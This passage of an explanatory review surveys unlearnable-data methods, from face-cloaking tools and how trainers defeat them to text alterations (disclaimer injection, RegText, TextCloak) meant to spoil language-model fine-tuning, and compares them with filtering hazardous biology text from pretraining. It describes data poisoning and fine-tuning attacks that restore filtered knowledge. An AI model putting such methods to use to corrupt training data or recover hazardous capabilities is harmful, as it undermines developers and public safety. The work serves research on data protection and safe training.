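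*Fawkes* claimed at least 95% protection however the company trained its model. The original version, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one feature extractor, the one its designers had used to compute the cloaks. The April 2021 version caused a 100% error rate on the extractor it targeted and worked against several others, but failed against MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces.

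Some of this is only weak evidence that waiting helps the trainer. MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tools failed against models that already existed. That is still bad for users, but the problem was poor transfer between models rather than the passage of time.

In a separate, more direct test of waiting, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures to fool four networks that were among the best in 2015. The changes also fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on later ones. The comparison with unlearnable examples is indirect because the experiment altered test pictures, not training data.

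Updating the tool doesn't restore the protection either. The new version of Fawkes had fooled one extractor every time, but when half of a user's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one, that extractor's error rate was only 6%.

A trainer who doesn't want to wait can use the protection tools to train a model that resists them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public pictures of half the celebrities through Fawkes and LowKey, then fine-tuned a feature extractor on the clean and altered copies together. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* reports that error rates for protected users fell from between 55% and 77% to between 5% and 8%. The rate for unprotected users had been 8%. This training is easier than adversarial training because the alteration is already fixed, so the trainer doesn't have to prepare for new ones. The researchers also trained a detector on pictures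 of 25 people. When tested on pictures of 20 other people, it found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered.

Unprotected images are an even bigger problem for this kind of system than for the classifiers in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The system searches for the closest match, so it needs only one good picture of a person, and a single unprotected photograph was enough to break the protection. A company could therefore defeat even perfect noise by using only photographs posted before the first protection tools came out.

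### What the protector could do

Protection tools could add secret randomness for each user, so that a trainer who trains a model on one person's altered pictures learns little about how another's were altered. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a tool an open problem and point out that it would not stop a trainer who waits.

A 2021 survey of anti-facial-recognition tools, also titled *SoK*, considers other options, including noise with a provable guarantee. That guarantee would have to cover future models. The closest attempt so far, a certificate from Wang, Xue and colleagues, doesn't even cover trainers who use adversarial training today.

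The survey also suggests that online platforms could protect pictures for their users. This would protect more pictures of each person, since a platform can alter those that friends and strangers upload as well as the person's own. Platforms could also limit how many pictures a visitor may download, tighten access permissions and get better at detecting scrapers. These additional measures don't depend on noise, and a platform can change them later, which it can't do with noise. However, they don't protect pictures that a company has already collected.

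Researchers disagree about whether temporary protection is worth having. Ben Zhao, one of the researchers behind Fawkes, told UChicago CS that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think these tools can do harm, because people may post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline, believing them safe. They favour legislation instead. A post on ICLR Blogposts also calls legislation the most promising approach, but argues that a technical stopgap would help because laws move slowly.

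A stopgap's value depends on how long the data stay useful to the trainer. Faces are a hard case because they change slowly. A company protecting this month's prices might need the noise to last only a few weeks, but a laboratory method for making something dangerous could stay useful for decades.

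## Can text be made unlearnable for language models?

A dangerous laboratory method would most likely reach a language model as text, and someone protecting that text can't hide noise in words the way Huang and colleagues hid it in pixels. Since 2023, researchers have instead tried swapping words, inserting rare ones, adding warnings and rewriting whole questions. The most recent method harms models far more than the earlier ones, but on some tasks a model trained on the altered text still learns most of what it would have learned from the original.

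### Why text is harder to alter

A colour value in an image can change by 8 on a scale of 255 without anyone noticing. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words with no intermediate values between them, and swapping even one can ruin a sentence. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) gives the example of "I love you" becoming "I the you". The usual method of making noise changes each value slightly in the direction the gradient gives, so it doesn't work on words, which can't be changed by small amounts.

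A shortcut also needs something to predict. In the image experiments it predicted a label such as "bird", which thousands of pictures shared. People mostly fine-tune large language models on questions or instructions *x* with written answers *y*, and the loss adds up over the tokens of the answer:

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Each term measures how improbable the next token of the answer is under the model, given the question and the answer so far. Most written answers differ from one another, so no single pattern in the questions can predict them all.

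Pretraining makes text even harder to protect. Zhang and Sun (2026) point out in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* that modern language models can recover a sentence's meaning despite noise and rewording, and that changes large enough to prevent this often spoil the text for people too.

### From swapped words to symbols

Li and colleagues adapted the error-minimizing method to text. The surrogate still trains for a few steps at a time, but between rounds the protector swaps one word in each text instead of adjusting pixels. To choose the swap, the protector estimates its effect on the loss:

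change in loss ≈ ( *e*(*s*) − *e*(*w*) ) · ∇*L*

Here *e*(*w*) is the embedding of the current word *w* (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network), *e*(*s*) is the embedding of a possible substitute, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *e*(*w*). One matrix multiplication scores every word in the vocabulary as a substitute at every position, and the protector picks the swap that should lower the loss most.

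For film reviews, the substitute had to be reasonably close in meaning to the original word, but the method still replaced "lightness" with "commander-in-chief" in a review that praised a film's "humor and lightness". The researchers dropped this rule for news articles and reading-comprehension passages because it made the search too slow. Even without it, one round of swaps took about four hours for 3,200 news articles.

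The swaps stopped small networks from generalising, and the new words were little more than labels. In the news data, the four categories shared no new words after the first round, and in each category five words accounted for at least 91% of the swaps. In the reading-comprehension data, every swap was within one word of the answer. The surrogate's parameters were still random in the first round, yet its swaps from that round protected the reviews and news articles better than those from the last round.

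So Li and colleagues added symbols by hand, putting "@" at the end of negative film reviews and "!" at the end of positive ones. This was enough to keep BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, from learning to tell positive from negative in clean reviews. In another test, they inserted the letter "a" into every news article in the "World" category. Much like the image classifier that failed only on birds, the trained model then classified only 1.5% of clean World articles correctly, compared with 93% of the others.

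They also tested protecting a smaller share of the data. When 95% of the film reviews carried symbols, adding them to the clean 5% raised accuracy by one point, whereas unaltered copies would have raised it by six. Training on the clean 5% alone therefore came within six points of training on all the reviews unaltered. When 80% of the reading comprehension examples were protected, adding them to the clean 20% lowered the score by nine points, whereas unaltered copies would have raised it by 12. A model that learns to look for a symbol next to the answer apparently gets worse at finding answers without one.

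The symbols are easy to remove once a trainer suspects them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for removing bias from data might remove them, but argue that most existing ones work only when the bias is known in advance. However, a simple count would reveal a symbol that appears in every review of one kind and none of the other. The method also needs a label, or an answer that appears in the passage, to attach the symbol to.

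### Rare words as false clues

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, took their markers from the dataset's own vocabulary. Their method, RegText, needs no surrogate. It scores each word *w* for each label *y*:

score = log₂ [ *p*(*w*, *y*)³ / ( *p*(*w*) *p*(*y*) ) ] − 2 log₂(1 + *F*)

The first term is large when the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. Cubing the joint probability stops words that occur only once from dominating. The second term penalises words with a high frequency *F*. In film reviews, "good" is strongly linked to the positive label, but it is common and is real evidence that the reviewer liked the film. The director's name "Nolan" is also linked to positive reviews, but it is rarer and doesn't make a review positive. RegText inserts such top-scoring words at random places in the texts.

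Java and colleagues tested six language models and compared each result with the model's zero-shot baseline. On film reviews, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.6% before fine-tuning, 97.8% after fine-tuning on clean reviews and 87.5% after fine-tuning on protected ones. Five of the six models scored below their baselines. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 34.5% to 91.0% with clean data but only to 38.0% with protected data.

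A third experiment trained the models on ten tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and tested them on 18 others. This is closer to acquiring a general skill, and RegText was less effective. Mistral-7B's score rose from 15.4% to 66.1% with clean data and to 57.9% with protected data, so RegText blocked only 16% of the gain. It blocked more of Llama-3.1-8B's gain, which fell from 31.3 points to 12.5. Inserting random words from the vocabulary instead reduced Llama's gain to 20.3 points, so more than half of RegText's effect on Llama came from inserting words at all, regardless of which ones.

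Replacing words with synonyms and adding spelling mistakes recovered about a third of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost. A trainer could do much better by skipping fine-tuning and putting four clean worked examples in the prompt, which raised the original model's score from about 34% to 59%, not far below the 65% it reached after fine-tuning on clean data. With the same four examples, the model fine-tuned on RegText data scored 16 points lower than the original.

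### Warnings that trigger safety training

Zhang and Sun's method, Disclaimer Injection, doesn't need labels. The protector adds a stern warning, picked at random from 50 written by GPT-5.1, to the start of each training question. In their example, a question about what happens if you rub an old lamp begins with "This product may cause serious injury if used without professional guidance."

The idea relies on alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and have it refuse dangerous requests. Zhang and Sun found that hazardous requests produce different internal activity from ordinary ones, and a small classifier could tell the two apart with about 91% accuracy. They expected that a warning would make the model process a harmless question as if it were hazardous, and that fine-tuning on thousands of such questions would make it do this routinely.

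To look for the habit, Zhang and Sun skipped one layer of the network at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. Some layers hardly mattered in a model fine-tuned on clean questions but mattered a great deal in one fine-tuned on questions with warnings. When they copied those layers from the second model into the first, the first began to fail on the task too, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed mostly the same. This is good evidence about where the damage is, but weaker evidence that those layers handle safety, because Zhang and Sun chose them by comparing the two models.

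The main experiment fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on four question-answering datasets, with GPT-5.1 judging whether the answers were correct.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on clean questions | Fine-tuned on questions with warnings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.39% | 38.41% | 39% |
| TruthfulQA | 60.97% | 41.46% | 32% |
| FreshQA | 39.68% | 4.01% | 90% |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.30% | 26.53% | 52% |

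Zhang and Sun describe the HotpotQA result as a 65% drop, apparently because the clean score is 1.65 times the protected one. The real drop is 39%. That is still far larger than the drop from two older word-changing methods they tried, neither of which lowered the HotpotQA score by more than two points.

The table has no zero-shot baseline, so we can't tell how much the warnings reduced the benefit of fine-tuning. If LLaMA could already answer 38% of the HotpotQA questions before fine-tuning, it learned nothing from the protected data, but if it could answer only 20%, it learned a good deal despite the warnings. The 4% on FreshQA looks like damage to abilities the model already had, but without the starting score that is a guess.

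To imitate a trainer who adapts, Zhang and Sun had a language model paraphrase every protected question before fine-tuning. Scores changed by less than 3%. But they told the paraphraser to preserve the meaning, which includes the warning. They did not report what happens if the trainer deletes the warning, which seems the obvious countermeasure. The warning is a separate sentence at the start, usually has nothing to do with the question, and recurs many times if the whole dataset shares one pool of 50 warnings. A trainer could find the warnings by counting repeated opening sentences, or ask a language model to remove anything irrelevant to the question.

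The method also depends on safety training, and Zhang and Sun acknowledge that it may fail on models with little or none. It can still work when that training comes after the protected data. In one experiment, they trained an unaligned LLaMA-3-8B on the protected data and then aligned it. The model scored 29.1% on TruthfulQA, compared with 56.5% when the data were clean. But someone seeking a dangerous capability would probably choose a model that never gets any safety training, and this experiment does not cover that case.

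### Training a rewriter to do harm

The methods so far add something to a text and rely on the model to learn that addition. *TextCloak*, from July 2026, instead measures how much harm an alteration does and trains a language model to write more harmful ones. The method changes only the questions, leaving the answers and any multiple-choice options as they were.

Training the rewriter is a loop:

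1. The rewriter, which starts as an ordinary Llama-3-8B, produces four versions of a small batch of questions.
2. For each version, the protector fine-tunes a fresh copy of a surrogate, Qwen3-8B, for one step.
3. The protector measures each copy's loss on a few clean questions, usually eight, that were not in the batch.
4. The protector scores the four versions and adjusts the rewriter so that versions like the better ones become more likely.

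The score, or reward, for each version is

*r* = *D* + min(*S* − 0.9, 0) + min(*N* − 0.9, 0)

*D* is the surrogate's loss on the clean questions after training on that version, minus its loss after training on the originals. *S* measures how similar the new text is in meaning to the old, and *N* measures how natural it is. The last two terms reduce the reward only if *S* or *N* falls below 0.9, so the rewriter gets no extra reward for making the text more similar or natural than that.

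This is close to the protector's original two-level problem, which Fowl and colleagues called intractable to solve directly. *TextCloak* gets around the difficulty by using reinforcement learning, which requires only a score for each version, so the protector doesn't have to backpropagate through the surrogate's training. It also replaces the whole training run with a single step.

The rewritten questions look ordinary. For example, the rewriter inserted the phrase "After locating the other endpoint" into one mathematics problem. Three people and three language models rated the rewritten questions 2.91 out of 3 for usefulness, compared with 2.99 for the originals. Training the rewriter took 1.5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset, and the trained rewriter could process a whole training set in under ten minutes.

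In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on protected versions of six datasets, which lowered its average score by 17.7 points compared with clean data. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question lowered the score by 2.7 points, more than any of four other methods did: RegText, a version of Li and colleagues' word substitution, and two sets of trigger words designed for image captions.

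### Withholding a skill or damaging a model

An average drop of 17.7 points could mean two quite different things. The protected data might withhold a skill, leaving the model no better than before fine-tuning. Or it might damage the model, so that the model loses abilities it already had. The zero-shot baseline separates the two:

share of gain blocked = (clean score − protected score) / (clean score − zero-shot score)

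At 0%, the model learns as much from the protected data as from clean data, and at 100% it learns nothing. Above 100%, training on the protected data makes the model worse than it was before. The table shows this measure for the Qwen3-8B results. The last column is capped at 100% because a trainer whose model gets worse can go back to the original.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on protected data | Gain blocked |
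|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% | 43% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% | 72% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% | 100% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% | 100% |

On MATH, a trainer who had only protected problems would still get more than three-quarters of the benefit. The 22% loss overstates what the rewriter learned to do, because more than half of the four-point drop came from ordinary rewording. When the researchers used Llama-3-8B as a plain paraphraser, without reinforcement learning, the model trained on its output scored 36.3%.

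ARC-Challenge and MedQA account for three-quarters of the drop in the six-dataset average. The model finished 41 points below its starting score on ARC-Challenge and 22 points below on MedQA, so most of the drop on these two datasets came from damage to abilities it already had. The average drop on the other four datasets was 6.5 points.

The HumanEval result is too uncertain to be strong evidence. The test set had 32 problems, so the difference between 74.0% and 72.9% over three runs is one answer out of 96. The MMLU-Pro scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points for the protected data, nearly half the gain from clean data.

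Damaging the trainer's model punishes unauthorised training better than just withholding the text's content, since the trainer ends up with a worse model and has wasted money. But damage adds little if the goal is to keep a capability out of a model, because the trainer still has the original. The original Qwen3-8B scores 78.7% on ARC-Challenge, so lowering the fine-tuned copy's score to 37.7% keeps no more from the trainer than holding it at 78.7% would have.

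The damaged model also probably kept its knowledge of science and learned a bad way of responding to questions. The 1,119 school-level questions it trained on all had correct answers. In the image experiments, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the final layer of models with failing scores and found that the models had learned useful features, but *TextCloak* reports no comparable test.

The same doubt applies to the gains. Before fine-tuning, another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 21.6% on ARC-Challenge, which is worse than guessing among four options. After training on about 1,100 clean questions, it scored 86.2%. A model can't learn that much science from so few questions, so most of the improvement must have come from learning to answer in the expected form. These experiments therefore mainly test whether protected text can stop a model from using what it already knows on a particular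 kind of question. Stopping a model from acquiring new knowledge is a separate problem, and closer to the one that dangerous capabilities pose.

### Other models, and pictures with text

The protector doesn't know which model a trainer will use, so the researchers also tested eight models that were not used to train the rewriter. The results varied widely. On ARC-Challenge, the protected data blocked 99% of Phi-4's gain but 45% of GPT-OSS-20B's. On MATH, they blocked between 17% and 59% of the gain in the four models tested. Adding random tokens occasionally lowered scores more than *TextCloak* did. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.2% on ARC-Challenge after training on questions with five random tokens at the end, compared with 59.7% after training on *TextCloak*'s questions.

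The protection also depends on how the trainer fine-tunes the model. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. The protection was relatively weak against full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter and is available to any trainer with enough computing power.

*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, studies vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and produce a written answer. The method adds error-minimizing noise to the picture and a few trigger words to the question, and optimises both so that the model's answer depends on them. On five models that the protector had not used as surrogates, the main versions of the method mostly lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points, a small part of the gain from fine-tuning. On questions about text in photographs,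 for example, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy from 14.5% to 82.0% with clean data and to 76.0% with protected data, so the method blocked 9% of the gain.

Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, got a much stronger effect by changing the captions instead of the pictures. They removed every reference to Donald Trump from the captions of his photographs and added Joe Biden's name. With 20 or more such pictures, a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 never identified Trump correctly, whereas error-minimizing noise left its accuracy at 90% or above. But the caption is the text that the model learns to produce, so this is closer to mislabelling the data than to hiding noise in it. Readers also can no longer learn from the captions who is in the picture.

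### Paraphrasing, dilution and repair

*TextCloak* tested its protection against trainers who suspect that the text has been altered and respond by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation, stripping extra spaces, paraphrasing it or using adversarial training. The protection remained effective against all five methods. Adversarial training helped the trainer most, and removing punctuation helped least.

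Adversarial training nearly eliminates most noise in images but has a weaker effect here. Tao and colleagues' theorem applies when the trainer's perturbations are large enough to reach the clean original. *TextCloak* adds and rearranges words, and small perturbations to a sentence's embeddings probably can't undo that. Paraphrasing may fail because a faithful paraphrase keeps the added content, as it did with the warnings.

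Most surprisingly, protecting only 20% of the training questions lowered accuracy about as much as protecting all of them. The researchers built training sets of 1,000 questions, mixing protected questions with clean ones from a similar dataset. With 20% protected, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 40.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 62.7% to 32.0% on MedQA. By contrast, adding protective noise to a fifth of the images in CIFAR-10 hardly lowered accuracy.

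A stronger version of the test gave the trainer clean copies of the same dataset, as if some of the originals had leaked. With 20% of the data protected, accuracy was 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and 31.3% on MedQA. When an intermediate share was protected, the clean copies restored some of the lost accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but they no longer helped once the share reached 80%.

Images with error-minimizing noise add little to training, whereas *TextCloak*'s questions train the model to give worse answers, and 200 of them outweighed 800 clean ones. *TextCloak* would therefore be useful to a protector who controls only a small part of the trainer's data, the situation in which image noise is least effective.

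The protection works only if the trainer can't tell which questions are lowering the model's score. A trainer whose model falls from 91% to 41% on a clean test set will look for the cause, and can find it by training on one source at a time. Leaving out the protected fifth would bring the score back to about 91%. Finding the protected questions is much harder if they are scattered among millions of documents from unknown sources, but results from 1,000 questions are weak evidence of whether the effect would persist at that scale.

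The trainer could also keep the damaged model and continue training it on clean text. *TextCloak* does not report testing this, and the dilution tests don't cover it because they mix clean and protected questions from the start. The method gives some reason to expect that the model would recover. The rewriter's reward depends on harm after a single step of fine-tuning, so the reward does not favor alterations whose effects outlast later training. Fine-tuning on clean images restored much of the accuracy of an image network trained on Wang and colleagues' provably unlearnable examples. Zhao and colleagues also note that later relearning can partly get around existing unlearnable examples.

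Repair is even simpler with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged. The trainer can delete the added parameters to recover the undamaged model, and training it on clean text should then work as well as if the protected text had never existed. A trainer who has no clean text on the subject can't retrain this way, so they lose the share of the gain that the protection blocks, which was 22% on MATH.

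## Would altering hazardous text do more than removing it?

Researchers have mostly tested unlearnable text on reviews, news articles and exam questions. Altering text that explains how to make a virus more transmissible might help keep language models from learning the method, depending on who controls the text and who trains on it.

A developer who wants a safe model controls all the text it trains on and can delete the hazardous parts, so altering them makes sense only if it works better than deletion. A publisher controls the text but not the training, and some of the people who train on it may want the dangerous skill. A scientific journal must also keep the methods it prints usable by researchers, even if models should not learn them. The journal's situation is the closest to the original problem of protecting photographs.

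### One clean source can be enough

A data owner only has to protect their own data, but someone trying to prevent a capability fails if the model learns it from any source.

Suppose 10,000 documents describe a hazardous technique, and publishers alter 90% of them so well that a model learns nothing from those. These publishers have protected their own data. But 1,000 clean documents remain, or 100 if publishers alter 99%, and a model may be able to learn the technique from those.

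We can't infer from the image experiments how much a model would learn from those 1,000. Adding noise to 80% of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only eight points, but a model learns much the same thing from one clean picture of a bird as from another. By contrast, some steps of a technique may appear in only a few documents, and a single missing step could make the rest useless.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the technique has 20 essential steps, each described in *k* documents, and a random 90% of documents carry the protection. At least one clean document describes a given step with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ. If different documents describe different steps, the clean documents cover all 20 with probability

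(1 − 0.9ᵏ)²⁰

This is 0.02% if each step appears in 10 documents and 90% if each appears in 50. The same coverage could therefore work almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on how many documents contain each step. The calculation is crude, because a model may need to read a step several times or may work out a missing one from general biology.

Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

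### What deletion achieves

Deleting hazardous text meets the strict standard that Liu and colleagues proposed for unlearnable data, because a model gains nothing from text it never sees. For a developer, even a perfect unlearnable example is therefore no better than deletion, unless it also makes the model worse at the hazardous subject or preserves something useful in the document.

The most extensive test of deletion comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter works like this:

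1. A language model lists the technical terms in about 15,000 papers on threat-related biology. The researchers keep 6,178 terms that are common in those papers compared with general biology papers.
2. A program flags every document in the corpus that contains at least two of the terms.
3. The strong filter deletes all the flagged documents. The weak filter does the same for most of training, but in the final phase, which uses more scientific text, a small classifier reviews the flagged documents and keeps the ones it judges harmless.

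The strong filter removed about 8% of documents from the main training phase and 9% from the final one. In one test, the word list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of everything it flagged was harmless. Even when the classifier reviewed flagged documents from both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to threats but not itself dangerous. Models can often guess the answers, and always choosing the longest option gets 46% right. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, called cloze, they measured the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together.

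| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score 25% on either version, so the strong filter removed all the measurable knowledge on the cloze test and a little over two-fifths of it on the multiple-choice test. General knowledge hardly changed. But the unfiltered model was weak. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but trained on far more text, scores 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. Removing knowledge from a stronger model could be harder.

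The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, most of which fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, for example, cost more than $200,000 to make.

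Other studies give very different estimates of how long the effects of filtering last. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from Wikipedia, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from a collection of educational web pages.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Still resistant after about 300 million tokens |
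| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Matched an unfiltered model after 85 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Matched an unfiltered model after 0.1 million tokens |

The figures measure different things: O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to specialist questions, while the other two studies measured how well the model predicts text on the subject. A model can get better at predicting that text by picking up vocabulary and style, long before it knows the facts. The attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that undid each model's filtering fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a fixed rate, so a better-tuned attack might have needed fewer than 300 million tokens.

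Deletion also seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to push into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without any precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can find and remove.

### Teaching the model false biology

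O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether altering text could work better than deleting it. They expected that a model taught wrong facts would be harder to retrain than one taught nothing about the subject, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce two false versions of the threat-related papers. The subtle version changed numbers, organisms and technical terms in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice. The crude version kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the content with muddled school biology. They mixed each version into the final phase of training for a model whose earlier training data had been through the strong filter.

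Neither version clearly helped. The false papers slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack as measured by multiple-choice questions, but under other attacks they made no difference or made the model less resistant. The papers often raised the model's score on threat-related questions, although they were supposed to contain no correct information about threats. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it guess. They also note that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false account that the model could learn.

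This is the most direct comparison available between altering hazardous text and deleting it, and deletion alone did about as well. It doesn't test unlearnable examples, though, because the false papers would be useless to a scientist and nobody optimised them to impair learning. There appears to be no published test of unlearnable text at pretraining scale. *TextCloak*, the strongest text method so far, altered only fine-tuning data.

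*TextCloak*'s approach may not carry over to pretraining, because it alters questions and leaves their answers alone. Pretraining documents usually aren't divided into questions and answers, and the model learns to predict every token. An alteration would have to spoil what the model learns from a paper's correct statements while leaving those statements in place. A model also typically trains on each pretraining document only once or a few times, whereas the image networks trained on the same pictures dozens of times, so the model might be less likely to learn a shortcut.

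### Using deleted text as a negative example

Glarou and Jaggi did improve on deletion, by changing the training rather than the text. They first removed the fifth of the corpus with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the parameters to raise the loss. The model learns normally from the rest of the corpus while repeatedly becoming worse at predicting medical text.

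The test was how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with gradient ascent, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold for a model with 113 million parameters, so it grew with model size. General performance hardly changed, but performance in biology fell somewhat more than it did with filtering alone.

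Two million tokens is still a trivial amount of fine-tuning, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so the comparison is more useful as evidence about method. At the smallest size, gradient ascent beat six other ways of suppressing medical knowledge, including four that specified what the model should predict instead. Training a model away from correct answers may be easier than training it toward false ones, which would fit the failure of the corrupted biology papers. But gradient ascent requires control of the training, and a publisher can only change the text.

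### Deleting less than a whole document

The main drawback of deletion is that it also removes harmless material. For example, a news report on a drought may contain one sentence about a disease, and deleting the whole report loses the rest. Altering documents could in principle avoid that loss, but so can deleting smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a neighbouring subject worth keeping. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

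With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, so the two methods differed much less on the exams than in text prediction. The models with token filtering gave less accurate answers to ordinary health questions but were only slightly worse at biology.

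Replacing the medical words with placeholders was more effective than leaving them in place. Under fine-tuning, the model trained with placeholders took roughly four times as many tokens to catch up as the model trained with the words visible. A model seems to learn something useful from seeing medical terms in context, even when it isn't trained to predict them. That is a bad sign for unlearnable text, which has to keep the hazardous words readable.

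Another argument for keeping hazardous text in some form is that a model may need to recognise a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the placeholder model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If that's right, a developer can remove the knowledge and still have a model that refuses questions about it.

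### Hazardous text that the filter misses

Deletion also has incomplete coverage, because every document the filter misses stays in the corpus as clean training text. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything that looks remotely medical, but this makes the model somewhat worse at other subjects.

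Shilov and colleagues measured the same effect with children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to keep a 64-million-parameter model from learning Spanish, and deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through.

Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, lets the model learn the unwanted subject in a part of the network that the developer can remove. The developer reserves a small set of parameters for the subject, and text labelled as about that subject can change only those. The model trains on some of the text known to be harmless with the reserved parameters switched off, so that it learns to work without them. The rest of the corpus, including any hazardous text that the labels missed, trains the whole network. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters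 to zero.

The method works on unlabelled text because even unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the parameters that had already specialised in Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about a million tokens. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

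On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than deleting the biology articles did, even when medicine, chemistry and environmental articles were deleted too. It also preserved more knowledge of related subjects than that broader deletion. But it slowed training by about 5%, and it was no harder to undo than the broader deletion: both took about 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to reverse. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept because their models were far smaller than commercial ones. For a developer worried about missed documents, the method still looks more promising than unlearnable text, because hazardous text has to be found and labeled before it can be altered.

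### Information supplied at the time of use

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 difficult questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A safeguard added after training largely prevented this, but failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model on threat-related text.

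This weakness limits every method that controls what a model learns, and it is probably worse for altered text than for deleted text. Deleting a paper from the corpus also leaves it on the web, but a publisher who alters a paper so that people can still read it leaves it online in a form that a model can presumably read too. An AI system with a search tool could find the paper and follow its instructions without having been trained on it. Rathi and Radford raise a related concern, that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples found through search.

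Filtering may still help in such cases, because a model that has to look up basic facts and reason through them at length produces more for a monitoring system to examine than one that can answer directly.

### Publishing for trainers you don't control

Like the owner of a photograph, a publisher has only one chance to alter a text. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* adds that people who alter their data usually have no access to the trainer's model, so they don't find out whether the protection worked. A publisher of hazardous text might learn of a failure only when someone used a model trained on it.

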